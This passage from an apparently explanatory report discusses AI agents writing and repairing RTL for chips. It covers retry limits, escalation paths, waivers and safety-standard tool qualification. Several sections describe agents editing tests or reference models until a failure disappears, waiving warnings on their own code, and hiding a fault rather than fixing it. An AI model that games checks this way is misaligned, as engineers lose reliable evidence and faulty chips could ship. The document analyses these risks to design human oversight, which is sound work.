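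AI is also useful for drafting assertions, but a draft should not count as evidence until it passes three checks. The formal tool should show that the assertion's condition can occur, the assertion should detect some relevant mutants (deliberately introduced bugs), and an engineer should compare it with the specification. The first two checks are automatic, so the engineer reads only the assertions that pass them.

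A good AI reviewer is worth running before a testbench exists. It can find a misread specification in seconds, and even two or three false alarms for every real bug may be acceptable at that stage. Each team has to measure the rates of missed bugs and false alarms on its own code, because the models in the table differ so much. A test should confirm each alarm before the code is changed, because an agent that rewrote every module GPT-5.4 flagged would rewrite 275 correct ones.

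The evidence does not support accepting a design because an AI reviewer or an AI-written testbench passed it. Even two missed bugs in 1,000 small modules matter, because either one could make a chip that contains all of those modules lose data. When an AI reviewer passes a module, engineers have reason to look at other modules first, but the passed module still has to go through simulation and formal checks.

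## What should happen when AI output fails a check?

When the agent's FIFO fails Karl Meyer's test at six stored items, the simulator reports that "almost full" was low when the test expected it to be high. The message doesn't show which of the two values is wrong. An agent that treats every mismatch as a design error will keep editing the RTL, and an agent that can also edit the test may make the mismatch disappear without fixing anything.

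### Four possible sources

| Source of the failure | FIFO example | Harm from a wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The RTL raises the signal at seven items | Relaxing the test hides the fault |
| Test | The testbench expects the signal at five items | Changing the RTL to match breaks a correct design |
| Specification | One page asks for two free slots and another for three | The agent picks one, which was the architect's decision to make |
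| Tool setup | The simulator compiles an old copy of the file | Every edit to the current file fails in the same way |

Foster reports that design errors were the leading cause of functional flaws in the 2022 Siemens survey, and that engineers also often complain of changing, incorrect and incomplete specifications. The survey predates AI agents, which write many of the tests as well as the designs.

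*DVBench* (Qian, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a good agent's tests reject a correct design. Agents had to write a complete testbench from a specification for each of 95 designs. They could simulate the correct design but not read its code. The best combination, GPT-6 Astra running in Codex, wrote testbenches that accepted the correct design on 90 tasks. On the other five, a failure would have revealed nothing about the design. A real team would probably see more false failures, because it has no correct design to try its tests on.

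Some of the 90 good testbenches could also fail a correct design later. In 26 of them, the reference model made at least one wrong prediction when Qian and colleagues fed it new input sequences.

Agents also fail more often when repairing tests than when repairing designs. *Is Agentic AI Ready for Real-World Hardware Engineering?* (2026) tested two agents on 511 issues from hardware projects. Claude Code failed to resolve 74% of the testbench bugs, compared with 63% of the bugs in control logic and state machines. For OpenHands with GPT-5.2, the figures were 79% and 68%. These agents are now several model generations old, but the comparison supports sending suspected test faults to a person early.

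If a specification is faulty, a model can follow it exactly and still fail the test. Shen and colleagues tested seven models on 206 VHDL problems, eight of which no model solved. When the researchers read those eight, they found that their automatic translation had replaced state diagrams and waveforms with prose that left out part of the logic. In several cases, it had also described the inputs or control signals wrongly.

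Tool setup is the easiest source of failure to overlook. In their survey of agent systems, Liu and colleagues note that an outdated timing constraints file or an incompatible library version can cause failures even when the design file is present and correct.

### The counter that was right all along

The VHDL design failed because the model that wrote it had put a wrong constant in the testbench, and Shen and colleagues traced every revision. The design was a 64-bit Johnson counter, which starts with all its bits at 0. Each clock cycle, it shifts its bits one place to the right and fills the leftmost place with the opposite of the bit that dropped out. After 20 cycles it should therefore hold 20 ones followed by 44 zeros.

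The counter was correct in the first version, but the simulator reported four mismatches in 136 samples. The model then removed some surplus waiting steps that had made the testbench sample the output at the wrong moment, and one mismatch remained. In the next round it only reworded comments, so the result stayed the same. In the last round it corrected the expected value for cycle 20, which it had miscalculated when it first wrote the testbench. The counter then passed, with its logic unchanged since the first version.

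This run ended well, but the rule "retry until it passes" doesn't guarantee that. The rule stops when the design and the test agree, no matter which of them changed. The model could also have passed by adding a special case that made the counter produce the wrong value at cycle 20. But with a limit of two repairs, the system would have discarded a correct design. A retry limit is therefore safe only if reaching it sends the failure to someone who can diagnose it.

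Some automatic repair systems have this weakness built in. *PRO-V-R1* (2025) uses a language model to judge whether a failure comes from the design or from the test's reference model. If the failure is attributed to the reference model, the system revises that model until it matches the design. This works when the judgment is correct, but if the FIFO's failure were wrongly attributed to the reference model, the system would change the expected threshold from six to seven and report a pass.

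*VeriTrace* (2026) edits only the RTL, not the test. It keeps an edit if the number of mismatches falls and otherwise restores the earlier version, up to a fixed number of rounds. This prevents a repair from making the design worse, as measured by the test. But if the test contained a wrong expected value, the system would keep an edit that copied the error into the design.

### How many retries?

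Short runs of retries are often useful. In *FormalRTL* (2026), an agent repaired parts of a floating-point unit using counterexamples, which are input sequences from a formal tool that show a design is wrong. Five of the modules each needed between 0.25 and 5 repair rounds on average, and nearly all runs succeeded. When the researchers withheld the counterexamples on another module, the agent needed 21.3 rounds on average and succeeded in only 55% of its runs.

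A long run of failures may mean that the agent lacks information. *Evidence-Guided Repository-Level RTL Repair* (2026) explains that without a record of what each signal did in each clock cycle, many explanations fit the failure, and the agent tries them one at a time without getting closer to a fix. Kong and colleagues describe a similar problem in their system, which converts the specification into a structured description before writing the RTL. If that description is wrong, rewriting the RTL cannot fix the design.

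Each retry also gives a faulty design another chance to pass. If a testbench catches 90% of wrong versions, as in the earlier example, the chance that at least one of three wrong versions passes is about 27%.

A limit of three retries is a reasonable starting point for a small block, although no study has established the best number. The system should count retries per failure, because a count that resets each session sets no real limit. It should also stop early when further attempts no longer improve the result. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists this condition along with a change in the level of risk. Under that rule, the run would have ended when rewording the comments left the counter's mismatch unchanged.

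*Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) recommends that every automatic run end in one of five named states: success, nothing to do, blocked, stalled or exhausted. An error must never count as success. The names help the person who takes over, since a run blocked by a missing licence needs a different fix from one that has used up its retries.

### An escalation path

The following path is a constructed example for a chip team. The retry limit is illustrative, and a small company may give several of the roles to one person.

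| Step | Trigger | Evidence handed over | Who decides | What stays blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Automatic retries | A check fails | Failure log, waveform, random seed | The agent chooses the fix, and the unchanged checks accept or reject it | Merging the change |
| 2. Diagnosis | Three failed retries, no progress, or two checks that contradict each other | Every attempt with its result | The engineer on duty for failures | Merging, and further edits by the agent |
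| 3. Stronger or independent check | More than one source is still possible | The shortest input sequence that reproduces the failure, and the sources already ruled out | The same engineer, using the new result | Merging, and any work that relies on the disputed behaviour |
| 4. Block owner | The design needs a decision, or the requirement is unclear | The requirement, the value each check expects, the new result | The engineer responsible for the block | Synthesis of the block |
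| 5. Verification lead | An agreed test must change, people disagree, or another block is affected | All of the above, with a list of affected blocks and tests | The verification lead, with the owners of those blocks | Integration of every affected block |
| 6. Sign-off authority | Someone wants to proceed with a known failure or reopen a sign-off | The full record, the remaining risk, the options and any objections | The person accountable for the tapeout | Tapeout |

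The engineer first rules out the explanations that are easiest to check by confirming that the simulator compiled the current files, rerunning the test with the same seed, and comparing the expected value with the specification by hand. If the design still seems to be at fault, a technique from *RTLDetective* (2026) can narrow the search. Its agent predicts what value an internal signal should have had, forces the signal to that value in simulation, and checks whether the failure goes away. This points to the faulty logic without a correct copy of the design.

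A stronger check has to vary something that the earlier tests kept constant. Qian and colleagues describe a faulty FIFO that let new data through during the whole high half of the clock cycle instead of capturing it only at the clock edge. The agent's testbench changed its data only in the low half, so the fault never showed, and thousands more tests with the same timing would have missed it too.

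On this path, the block owner mainly decides what the circuit should do. *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification* (2025) recommends that the architect clear up an ambiguous specification before the agent continues. The architect then approves or rejects the agent's fixes and can edit the RTL directly, leaving the agent to rerun the checks.

The software has to enforce the blocks in the last column. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (2026) defines such a rule for software development. When a serious objection arises or the permitted recovery attempts run out, the system halts and reports the failed checks with their reasons. Only a person can then restart the work. If a recovery attempt succeeds, the change still has to pass the original checks before it can proceed.

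The evidence must also show how much each check established. *REFORGE* (2026), a system for repairing RTL, keeps the results of every attempt and ranks a full proof first, a proof limited to a set number of clock cycles second, and no check last. Without that distinction, a person at step 4 could mistake a five-cycle proof about the FIFO for a complete one, even though five cycles are too few to reach six items.

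The original scenario has to run again before anyone closes a failure. *Evidence-Guided Repository-Level RTL Repair* warns that agents lack a reliable way to tell whether a repair removed the fault or only the situation that exposed it. For example, an agent could make the FIFO refuse the sixth item, so the check at six items would never run again and its failure would disappear.

### Thresholds for going straight to a person

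Some problems should skip the lower steps. Architecture 2.0 defines an escalation threshold as a condition, set in advance, under which an automated process must stop relying on its current evidence and get stronger evidence, an independent review or a person's approval. The architect sets the thresholds because they depend on the consequences of an error as well as the AI tool's confidence.

Besides a failed tool check, the book names five such conditions. The examples and the suggested steps here are constructed:

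| Condition | FIFO example | Goes to |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt outside the tested range | The agent estimates power for a 64-slot FIFO from data on FIFOs with up to 16 slots | Stronger check |
| Coverage gap | No test fills the buffer while the receiver is stalled | Stronger check, then the verification lead if the gap remains |
| Security boundary | The FIFO will carry encryption keys | Block owner and a security reviewer |
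| Costly reversal | The layout is finished | Sign-off authority |
| Effect on another team or product | The sender relies on the two free slots | Verification lead |

These conditions apply even when every test passes. A FIFO that carries encryption keys needs a security review whether or not its "almost full" signal works, because an ordinary testbench won't check whether old keys remain in the memory.

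The book also calls for teams to decide what to change after a rejection, rather than only log it. The team may discard the design, narrow what the agent is allowed to do, add a missing check or make a weaker claim. For instance, if the FIFO works only with senders that have at most two items in transit, the team can state that limit in its specification.

### The FIFO on the path

The agent's first version raises "almost full" at seven items and fails Meyer's check at six. Its first retry, meant to correct a suspected delay, calculates the signal one cycle earlier. The check fails again because the signal is still low while six items are waiting. The second retry lowers the threshold to six. Meyer's check passes, but the agent's own testbench now fails because it requires the signal to be low at six.

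No design can pass both tests. A script compares the two failure logs, finds that the tests require opposite values in the same state, and ends the run with one retry unused. The merge stays blocked, and the agent cannot make any more edits.

The engineer on duty rules out the tool setup as the cause by confirming the file versions and repeating both failures. At least one test must be wrong, unless the specification is ambiguous. The engineer asks a colleague who has seen neither test to read requirement FIFO-7 and write down the values, because a formal proof would not settle a dispute about the threshold itself. The colleague writes "low at five, high at six".

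Ana Duarte, who owns the block, compares this with "two or fewer slots free" and confirms a threshold of six. Meyer corrects the agent's testbench, and both tests run again on the design with six items stored. Work on the failure ends at step 4, after perhaps an hour of people's time.

Suppose Duarte also asks the sender's team how many items can be in transit when the signal rises, and learns that it is three. The FIFO now meets its specification, but the chip could still lose data. The fix involves another team, so the question goes directly to the verification lead, who halts integration of both blocks. The architect can change the requirement to three free slots, which moves the threshold to five, or the sender's team can change the sender. If the requirement changes, Meyer's correct test will be out of date, and he must revise it before anyone uses it again.

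If the team discovers the fault after finishing the layout, a project manager may propose leaving the hardware unchanged and using software to slow the sender down. That means manufacturing a chip with a known fault, so it requires a waiver, which only the sign-off authority can grant.

### Waivers

Architecture 2.0 lists reviewing waived warnings as a task for expert reviewers, and it rules out waiving a verification concern because of a good score on a quick, approximate measure. It does not say who should grant each kind of waiver. A workable rule is to choose the person according to the damage the waiver could cause. A block owner can accept a warning about coding style, the verification lead can accept an untested case, and the sign-off authority must decide on anything that could put a known fault into the manufactured chip. Whoever grants the waiver should not have written the code.

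Siemens holds that the engineer keeps the authority to decide, including on sign-off, Harry Foster writes in iTnews Asia's *Agentic AI tackles RTL verification's productivity gap*. Siemens sells AI agents for this work, so its position also leaves its customers responsible for errors.

The agent that wrote the code should not be allowed to waive warnings about it. For example, an eight-slot FIFO can hold from zero to eight items, so its count needs four bits. Suppose the agent declares only three, and the lint program warns that the result of an addition may not fit. The agent may wrongly conclude that the count never goes above seven, the same mistake that led it to choose three bits. If it then waived the warning, the count would go from seven to zero at the eighth write, and the "almost full" signal would turn off just as the buffer became full. The agent also has an incentive to waive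 warnings, since a run without them counts as a success. It can collect the facts for a waiver, but a person should look at the warning and the code before reading the agent's argument.

The same warning can be harmless in another design. If a FIFO never stores more than seven items, three bits are enough to count them, and an engineer may reasonably waive the warning. The waiver should lapse as soon as someone allows the FIFO to use its eighth slot.

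Each waiver therefore needs a reason, a named owner and expiry conditions. It should lapse when the code it covers, the requirement or the relevant tool version changes, and at a fixed milestone even if nothing has changed. It should cover only one specific warning, because a waiver for "all width warnings in this file" would also cover future faults that nobody has seen. The waiver for the slow sender should record the software setting that prevents data loss, so that it lapses if a later software release removes the setting.

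### When a bug turns up after sign-off

Even a mature set of tests misses some faults. *BugGen* (2025) used language models to plant 1,000 realistic changes in five OpenTitan designs, and the project's regression tests missed 104 of them. Real bugs may be easier or harder to catch, so this result doesn't tell us how many remain in OpenTitan, but it shows why a team needs a plan for faults that surface late.

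The team's options depend on when it finds the bug. Before layout, an engineer can edit the RTL and verify it again. Reddi and Tschand warn in *The Trust Problem* that a fix after layout may require weeks of repeated physical design. Once the chip exists, the company can document the fault and work around it in software, recall the product, or order a respin. In 1994, Intel recalled Pentium processors that sometimes made division errors, at a cost of $475 million.

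The first step is to withdraw the sign-off for everything the fault could affect. This is usually more than one file, as in the bug fixes Cui and colleagues studied.

The next step is to look for the same mistake elsewhere, and provenance records are most useful here. If the three-bit count reached sign-off, the records might show that the same model version worked on 60 blocks, 14 of which contain a counter. An engineer could then write an assertion that the count must equal writes minus reads, and run it on those 14 blocks first. The team can also search for other blocks with the same prompt, specification version or waiver reason.

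The search should include human-written code as well as AI-written code, since people also declare counters one bit too short. Engineers can use the records to decide where to begin. Afterwards, the new assertion should stay in the regression tests. Sanchez Villalobos and colleagues do this in their own system, where every confirmed finding produces an assertion and, if possible, a test that reproduces the fault.

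The team should also find out how the bug got past each step. If a check failed and a later retry passed, the retry limit or the test needs to change. If a waiver let the bug through, the team needs to review other waivers that relied on the same reasoning.

### Can people keep up?

Every step after the automatic retries depends on people with time to think. The best evidence on whether they will have that time comes from software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026 at a company whose chief technology officer had asked for twice as many merged code changes per engineer.

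The number of proposed changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with at least one review comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

Converted to absolute numbers, the figures show where the extra work went:

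| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed changes | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by a person | 11 | 99 |

Careful review grew roughly in line with the number of reviewers, not the amount of code. Reviewers approved the other changes without comment or did not review them, and the number of changes with no human review grew about ninefold.

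The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and AI-written changes did not lead to more follow-up fixes. He and colleagues point out that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain, and that they can only rule out a sudden drop in quality. The missing reviews may therefore still have mattered. The results are even less reassuring for a chip team because the company, unlike a chip team, could reverse a bad change after release. The study covers one software company with unlimited AI budgets, and it was not a randomised experiment.

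People may also start to trust the automation too much. According to older research cited by He et al., operators gradually come to rely too heavily on automation when they cannot keep up with what they supervise. The rise in silent approvals fits that pattern but does not prove it, since some of those changes may have needed no comment. False alarms add to the workload. At the false-rejection rates of the weaker AI reviewers, most warnings are false, and an engineer who has dismissed twenty in a row may not read the next one carefully.

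Under a well-designed escalation path, agents may handle all the routine failures and leave engineers only the rare and difficult ones. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) warns that engineers then lose the practice they need to handle those difficult failures, and argues that escalation has to preserve people's skill and independent judgement. A team could set aside some routine failures for engineers to diagnose without AI. With the reviewers' agreement, it could also add known faults to the review queue and measure how many the reviewers catch.

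Nobody appears to have published comparable data for chip design. *VCDiag* (2025) cites a figure that verification engineers spend 47% of their time debugging, but this does not show how AI changes that share. A useful hardware study would measure how many AI-written changes people review, how long each escalation takes, how many failures end in a waiver, and how often a waived or retried failure is a real bug. It would also compare projects with and without agents, because Verification Academy's survey figures on AI use do not record these outcomes.

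Until such data exist, a team can at least limit its agents' output to what its reviewers can handle. If the engineers can diagnose 12 failures a day and the agents produce 20, the backlog grows by 40 in a five-day week. The safe response is to run fewer agents or improve the checks that produce false alarms. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, and deciding in advance which changes may skip human review.

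### Stopping too often or too late

A bug that reaches the manufactured chip costs so much that stopping to investigate almost any failed check seems justified. Stopping is worthwhile if pL > c, where c is the cost of stopping to investigate, L is the cost of such a bug, and p is the probability that the investigation prevents one. With invented values of $500 for c and $20 million for L, stopping is worthwhile whenever p is above 1 in 40,000.

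This calculation leaves out the limit on engineers' time. An engineer with 100 hours can spend an hour on each of 100 failures or six minutes on each of 1,000. At six minutes each, the engineer may approve the one real bug among them, so the extra stops lower p for every failure in the queue. Stops also cause delay. Most projects already run late, as Verification Academy reports, and most chips still need a respin, so the industry is suffering from both kinds of error.

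Architecture 2.0 suggests comparing possible checks by dividing how much each would change confidence in a decision by the resources it takes. In its example, an hour of expert review that finds a basic security flaw may be worth more than 100 hours of simulation that slightly improve a performance estimate. For the FIFO's threshold, spending five minutes with the specification is worth more than running random tests for another night.

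Teams can then use their own records to adjust the escalation path. If 95 of the last 100 failures that reached the block owner came from faulty tests, the team should repair the tests or improve the diagnosis before sending the owner more failures. If a bug is found after sign-off in code that failed a check and then passed on the ninth retry, the retry limit was too high.

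## What do safety standards and industry bodies already require?

If the FIFO goes into a car's braking controller, safety standards determine some of the company's controls. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, includes rules for the software tools engineers use in development. Aircraft electronics and industrial equipment have similar rules. Most are older than AI agents, but they cover any tool that could put a fault into a product or hide one.

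Carmakers have final responsibility for meeting ISO 26262. McLellan (2016) describes in *What Is Automotive Tool Confidence Level 1?* how the work passes down the supply chain to chip designers and the companies that sell them design software.

### How ISO 26262 classifies a tool

Clause 11 of the standard's Part 8 rates each use of a tool on two scales, which Siemens' *Clearing the Fog of ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* sets out. Tool impact is TI1 if the team can argue that a malfunction could neither introduce an error into the product nor fail to detect one, and TI2 in all other cases. Tool error detection is TD1 if the team has high confidence that it would prevent or detect the malfunction, TD2 if it has medium confidence, and TD3 otherwise. Together they give the tool confidence level, or TCL:

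| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. At TCL2 or TCL3, the company has to qualify the tool, which means gathering evidence that it is fit for the job.

The name "tool confidence level" causes confusion, and some vendors advertise TCL1 as the best grade. According to a vendor-written article in Semiconductor Engineering, TCL1 instead means that the team needs the least confidence in the tool, because something else will catch its errors, and this reading fits the table better.

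The rating depends on how the team uses the tool. Guo (2022), in *Renesas FuSa Support for Automotive (4)*, gives the example of a simulator. It is rated TI1 when engineers use it for a quick check before testing on the real hardware, because they rely on the hardware tests to decide whether the product is right. If simulation replaces some of those tests, the rating becomes TI2.

McLellan separates tools that can introduce an error, such as a synthesis tool, from tools that can only miss one, such as a simulator. An agent that writes both the FIFO and its testbench can introduce errors and miss them, so the team has to rate each job separately.

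### The FIFO with and without independent checks

An agent that writes the FIFO's RTL rates TI2, since a wrong threshold would go straight into the chip. The confidence level then depends on the checks that follow. These three flows are constructed examples:

| Checks after the agent writes the RTL | Error detection | Confidence level | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lint, plus a testbench and assertions that the same agent wrote | TD3 | TCL3 | Required |
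| Karl Meyer's tests of the "almost full" signal, with the agent's own tests for everything else | TD2 at best | TCL2 at best | Required |
| Meyer's tests of every requirement, plus formal proofs of properties that Ana Duarte approved, none of which the agent can edit | TD1, if the team can justify it | TCL1 | Not required |

A misreading of "two or fewer" would pass every check in the first flow but fail Meyer's test in the third. The model is equally unreliable in both flows, but the standard treats them very differently.

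An assessor will want evidence for the TD1 rating. A tool often cannot reach TD1 on its own, according to the article in Semiconductor Engineering, which suggests redundant tools or labour-intensive reviews of the tool's output. For the FIFO, the evidence could include how many planted faults Meyer's testbench catches and which past bugs it would have found.

Some familiar arguments for a good detection rating don't work for language models. Guo assigns medium confidence to detecting a code generator's errors because faulty code would very likely fail to compile, but most of the faulty designs from CodeV, a model trained on RTL, did compile. Guo also describes how testing with far more than 500 images could move an image-recognition training tool from TD3 to TD1. More runs of the agent's own testbench would not justify the same move for the FIFO.

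An automotive software project shows that a weak check can look convincing. *Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding assistant that Amazon Web Services built with the car-parts supplier AUMOVIO. Developers can run its "verify" function on any code themselves, because a check that the agent can skip is not reliable. Nine developers took part in a two-week pilot and reported using this function the most. But when the team scored code with simple pattern-matching rules, AI-written C code scored higher than the engineers' production code. Zinovyeva and colleagues attribute this to what the rules reward, not to better code. The scoring excludes rules that require an understanding of what the code does, so a clean score would be poor support for TD1.

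Reaching TCL1 for the agent also shifts part of the burden to other tools. Meyer's simulator and the formal tool can both miss errors, so they are rated TI2 and need their own confidence levels. Vendors often supply certificates for such tools, but Siemens warns that a certificate for a prescribed design flow may not be valid if the customer's flow differs even slightly.

That warning has a commercial dispute behind it. Cadence bases its safety documentation on TCL1 for whole flows, while Siemens validates individual tools and sells that as the better method. The article in Semiconductor Engineering argues against single-vendor flows, partly because code that one vendor's tools accept can raise useful warnings in another's. This argument matters more now that vendors sell agents together with the tools that check them. Buying the agent and all its checks from one company doesn't rule out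 TD1, but the customer should establish that an agent's misreading can't also reach the tests.

McLellan explains that TCL1 covers only cases where a tool receives good input and produces wrong output. Even when TCL1 is well supported, other parts of the safety process have to catch a wrong specification, such as one that reserves too few free slots for the sender.

### Why a model is hard to qualify

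ISO 26262 offers four ways to qualify a tool, and each runs into trouble with a language model:

| Method | Evidence needed | Difficulty with a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Increased confidence from use | A record of successful use in similar conditions | The record belongs to an older version or different prompts |
| Evaluation of the development process | Evidence of how the maker built the tool | A chip company can rarely inspect how a model was trained |
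| Validation | Tests of the tool against its own requirements | A pass on one prompt says little about another |
| Development to a safety standard | Proof that the maker followed such a standard | General-purpose models were not built this way |

The standard grades safety requirements from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. Guo reports that the standard highly recommends validation, development to a safety standard, or both for a TCL3 tool at ASIL D. Validation is therefore the realistic choice for a model that someone else has already trained.

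*Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026) explains that validation is difficult because small changes in a prompt can change the output substantially and unexpectedly, benchmark results vary with the wording of the prompt, and most benchmarks don't match particular engineering tasks. A model that designs an eight-slot FIFO correctly from one specification may fail when another engineer describes the same FIFO differently.

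The number of tests needed is another obstacle. EL-Sayed (2024), in *IEC 61508*, calculates that a team needs about three million hours without a failure to be 95% confident that software will run a million hours between failures. The same reasoning applies to attempts at writing a block. If the true error rate is p, the chance of n correct attempts in a row is (1 − p)^n. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in 1,000, a team needs about 3,000 attempts without an error, the point at which (0.999)^n falls to 0.05. These attempts must also be independent and resemble the real work.

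Current models would fail long before that. At GPT-5.6 Sol's 94.2% success rate on VerilogEval v2, the chance of getting even 100 attempts in a row right would be about 0.25%.

Successful qualification would also apply only to the version tested. Siemens states that a new tool version needs at least a review of its classification and may need recertification. If a provider updates a hosted model every few months, qualifying a version could take longer than the time a company then has to use it. The company can avoid unannounced changes by running a fixed copy of an open-weight model on its own computers, and it can reduce variation by turning off random sampling. However, the fixed copy would keep its errors, and its output may still change with the wording of the prompt.

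For these reasons, it is more practical to strengthen the checks until the agent reaches TCL1 than to qualify the model. Guo likewise recommends changing how a team uses hard-to-qualify open-source tools so that the tools' errors are easier to detect.

### Independent reviewers and safety anomalies

Part 2 of ISO 26262 sets different levels of independence for "confirmation measures". These include reviews of important safety documents, process audits, and an assessment of whether the product is safe enough.

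| Grade | Who carries out the measure |
|---|---|
| I0 | The measure is recommended; if the company does it, someone other than the work's author must do it |
| I1 | A different person |
| I2 | Someone outside the team, with a different direct superior |
| I3 | Someone from another department or organisation |

42how explains that at I3, the reviewer's department must be independent in management, resources and the authority to release the work. This protects the reviewer from pressure from a manager who wants to ship the chip. A second AI model can't provide that protection, and an AI reviewer is not a "different person" on any natural reading of the independence grades.

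The grades don't cover shared errors, however. A reviewer in another company could meet I3 and still rely on the same model that wrote the design. A company that uses AI tools therefore needs a rule about which models reviewers may use, and the review record should name the models used.

Part 2 of ISO (2018) also has a separate clause, 5.4.3, on managing safety anomalies, which are departures from what the team expected that could lead to harm. The organisation must tell the responsible people about each anomaly, resolve it or justify closing it, and escalate any that remain open. An agent that retries until a failure disappears would conflict with this duty if the failure could affect safety, because nobody would have assessed the failure.

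Analog Devices' *Field Monitoring and the Continuous Pursuit of Functional Safety* describes how the chip maker judges failures in products already in use. A failure does not count as a safety anomaly if a safety mechanism controls it or the system naturally goes into a safe state. A team of experts, usually functional safety managers, documents the decision. If the braking controller detects the FIFO's missing item and switches safely to a backup, the bug might not count as a safety anomaly, but the company might still have to make the chip again.

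### Aircraft electronics: check the output or qualify the tool

The aviation industry has used DO-254, its guidance for airborne electronic hardware, since 2000. It grades hardware by how serious a failure would be, with design assurance level (DAL) A the most serious. European and US regulators have since clarified it in matching documents, EASA's *AMC 20-152A Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH)* (2020) and the FAA's *Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware* (2022).

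DO-254 puts the tool's output before the tool. The company first identifies the tool, its version and its job, then establishes whether someone independently assesses the output. If so, the tool needs no qualification. If not, and the company can't rely on a relevant history of use, the requirements depend on the job and the level. Semiconductor Engineering's *What You Need To Know About Qualifying Tools For DO-254 Programs* describes them, and for an AI agent they would work out as follows:

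| The agent's job | DAL A or B | DAL C |
|---|---|---|
| Write RTL (a design tool) | Full design tool qualification | Basic qualification |
| Write tests (a verification tool) | Basic qualification | None |

Companies often already use independent assessment for synthesis and layout tools, by checking the netlist and testing the finished device. An AI agent's output could be assessed the same way, but EASA wants the assessment to cover, by independent means, every error the tool could introduce or fail to detect. Checking Meyer's four values for "almost full" would not be enough, because the agent could also have made a mistake in the reset logic or the order of the data.

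Two other EASA provisions are relevant to AI-written tests. Objective CD-6 calls for a review of every test to confirm that it suits its requirement and that the tests cover the requirement completely. EASA also treats a tool as a verification tool if it generates tests and uses coverage to decide when the requirements are fully verified. Vedantam's agent, which kept writing tests until coverage reached 100%, would count as one if a company used that result to decide that verification was complete. EASA accepts code coverage as evidence that the tests exercised the code, but not as evidence that they tested the requirements completely.

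For DAL A and B, engineers must also write down how the design should behave in abnormal and boundary conditions, and someone independent must validate the requirements. For the FIFO, that means specifying what "almost full" does at five and six items and what happens if the sender writes to a full buffer. In doing this, they would probably notice that "two or fewer" is unclear before an agent wrote any code.

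A company that relies on a tool's history has to show that the history is relevant and credible, and EASA doesn't accept history alone as qualification for a design tool. A model's record of writing thousands of other blocks would therefore at most support the case for qualifying it.

Neither document is mandatory, and the FAA states that its circular doesn't have the force of law. A company may choose another method, but in Europe it must show an equivalent level of safety and get EASA's approval. The airworthiness regulations behind both documents are binding, so a company can't ignore the problem the guidance addresses.

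### Industrial equipment

IEC 61508 is the general functional safety standard for industrial systems, and many sector standards build on it. Its current edition puts supporting tools into three classes, which EL-Sayed describes. They refer to executable software, so the examples for RTL are by analogy:

| Class | What the tool can do | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Its output contributes nothing to the code, directly or indirectly | An assistant that organises requirement documents |
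| T2 | It can miss an error but not create one | An agent that writes the testbench |
| T3 | Its output contributes to the code | An agent that writes the RTL |

A company must justify its choice of T2 and T3 tools, and for a T3 tool it also needs evidence that the tool conforms to its specification or documentation. It must also qualify each new version, which for an AI model that changes often is as demanding as anything in ISO 26262.

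EL-Sayed criticises the classes for leaving T1 tools without risk analysis, even when their errors could affect safety. AI makes this gap more serious because if an assistant introduces a mistake while tidying the FIFO's specification, both the agent and Meyer will work from the wrong text. An AI tool that rewrites requirements should therefore not count as T1 just because it writes no code.

The draft third edition replaces the classes with a scheme closer to ISO 26262's. As EL-Sayed described it in November 2024, the required confidence in a tool depends on the tool's impact on errors, the importance of the safety function, and how well the user can detect errors. For a tool that generates part of a function at the highest of four safety levels, the minimum confidence grade is 1 if the user checks the tool's direct output, 3 if the user checks only data derived from it, and 4 if the user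 checks neither. Checking the FIFO's RTL would be a check of direct output, and finding the fault later in the netlist would be a check of derived data.

Unlike ISO 26262, the draft always requires some evidence about the tool at the two highest safety levels. Good detection reduces the amount needed, but the company must still plan and document how it uses the AI agent.

The scheme appears in the voting draft of the standard's software part, which has a new mandatory annex on confidence in such tools (IEC, 2025). The hardware part is also close to publication. Voting on it closed on 13 November, and the text now refers to software tools (IEC, 2026). Most of the material on chips moves to a new part. The functional safety consultancy exida says this part has over 100 pages, compared with about 27 pages on semiconductors in the 2010 edition.

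### The next edition of ISO 26262 and the gap on AI

The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 still applies. According to ISO, a 12-week ballot on the draft of the next Part 8 opened on 14 October 2026, so it should close in early January 2027. The draft's scope still includes confidence in software tools. HORIBA MIRA's *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2025) gave the end of 2027 as the likely publication date for the whole new edition, subject to change. Systems already in development when it is published are exempt, so a company that starts work on a braking chip today can keep following the 2018 rules.

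UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) listed AI among the topics that the new edition needs to cover. That could mean AI inside the car, AI used in design, or both. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) already addresses AI inside the car, but it expressly gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI.

Two other documents do include AI as a design tool. A technical report from ISO/IEC (2024) covers the use of AI systems to design and develop safety-related functions, but, as a technical report, it sets no requirements. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, would also cover verification, according to BSI, the British standards body. The successor is not finished. ISO/IEC records that comments on the committee draft of its third part, which contains examples, closed in April 2026.

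As a first step, Otten and colleagues propose a scheme that a company could use in the meantime. It combines four levels of autonomy with three levels of impact to give a risk rating from minimal to high. An agent that writes the FIFO unattended and without review would rate high and need extensive validation and a fallback. ISO 26262, by contrast, would allow TCL1 for the same agent if later checks reliably caught its errors. For RTL, the quality of those checks is the better guide, since an engineer who watches an agent all day can still miss a wrong threshold.

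### What Accellera has done

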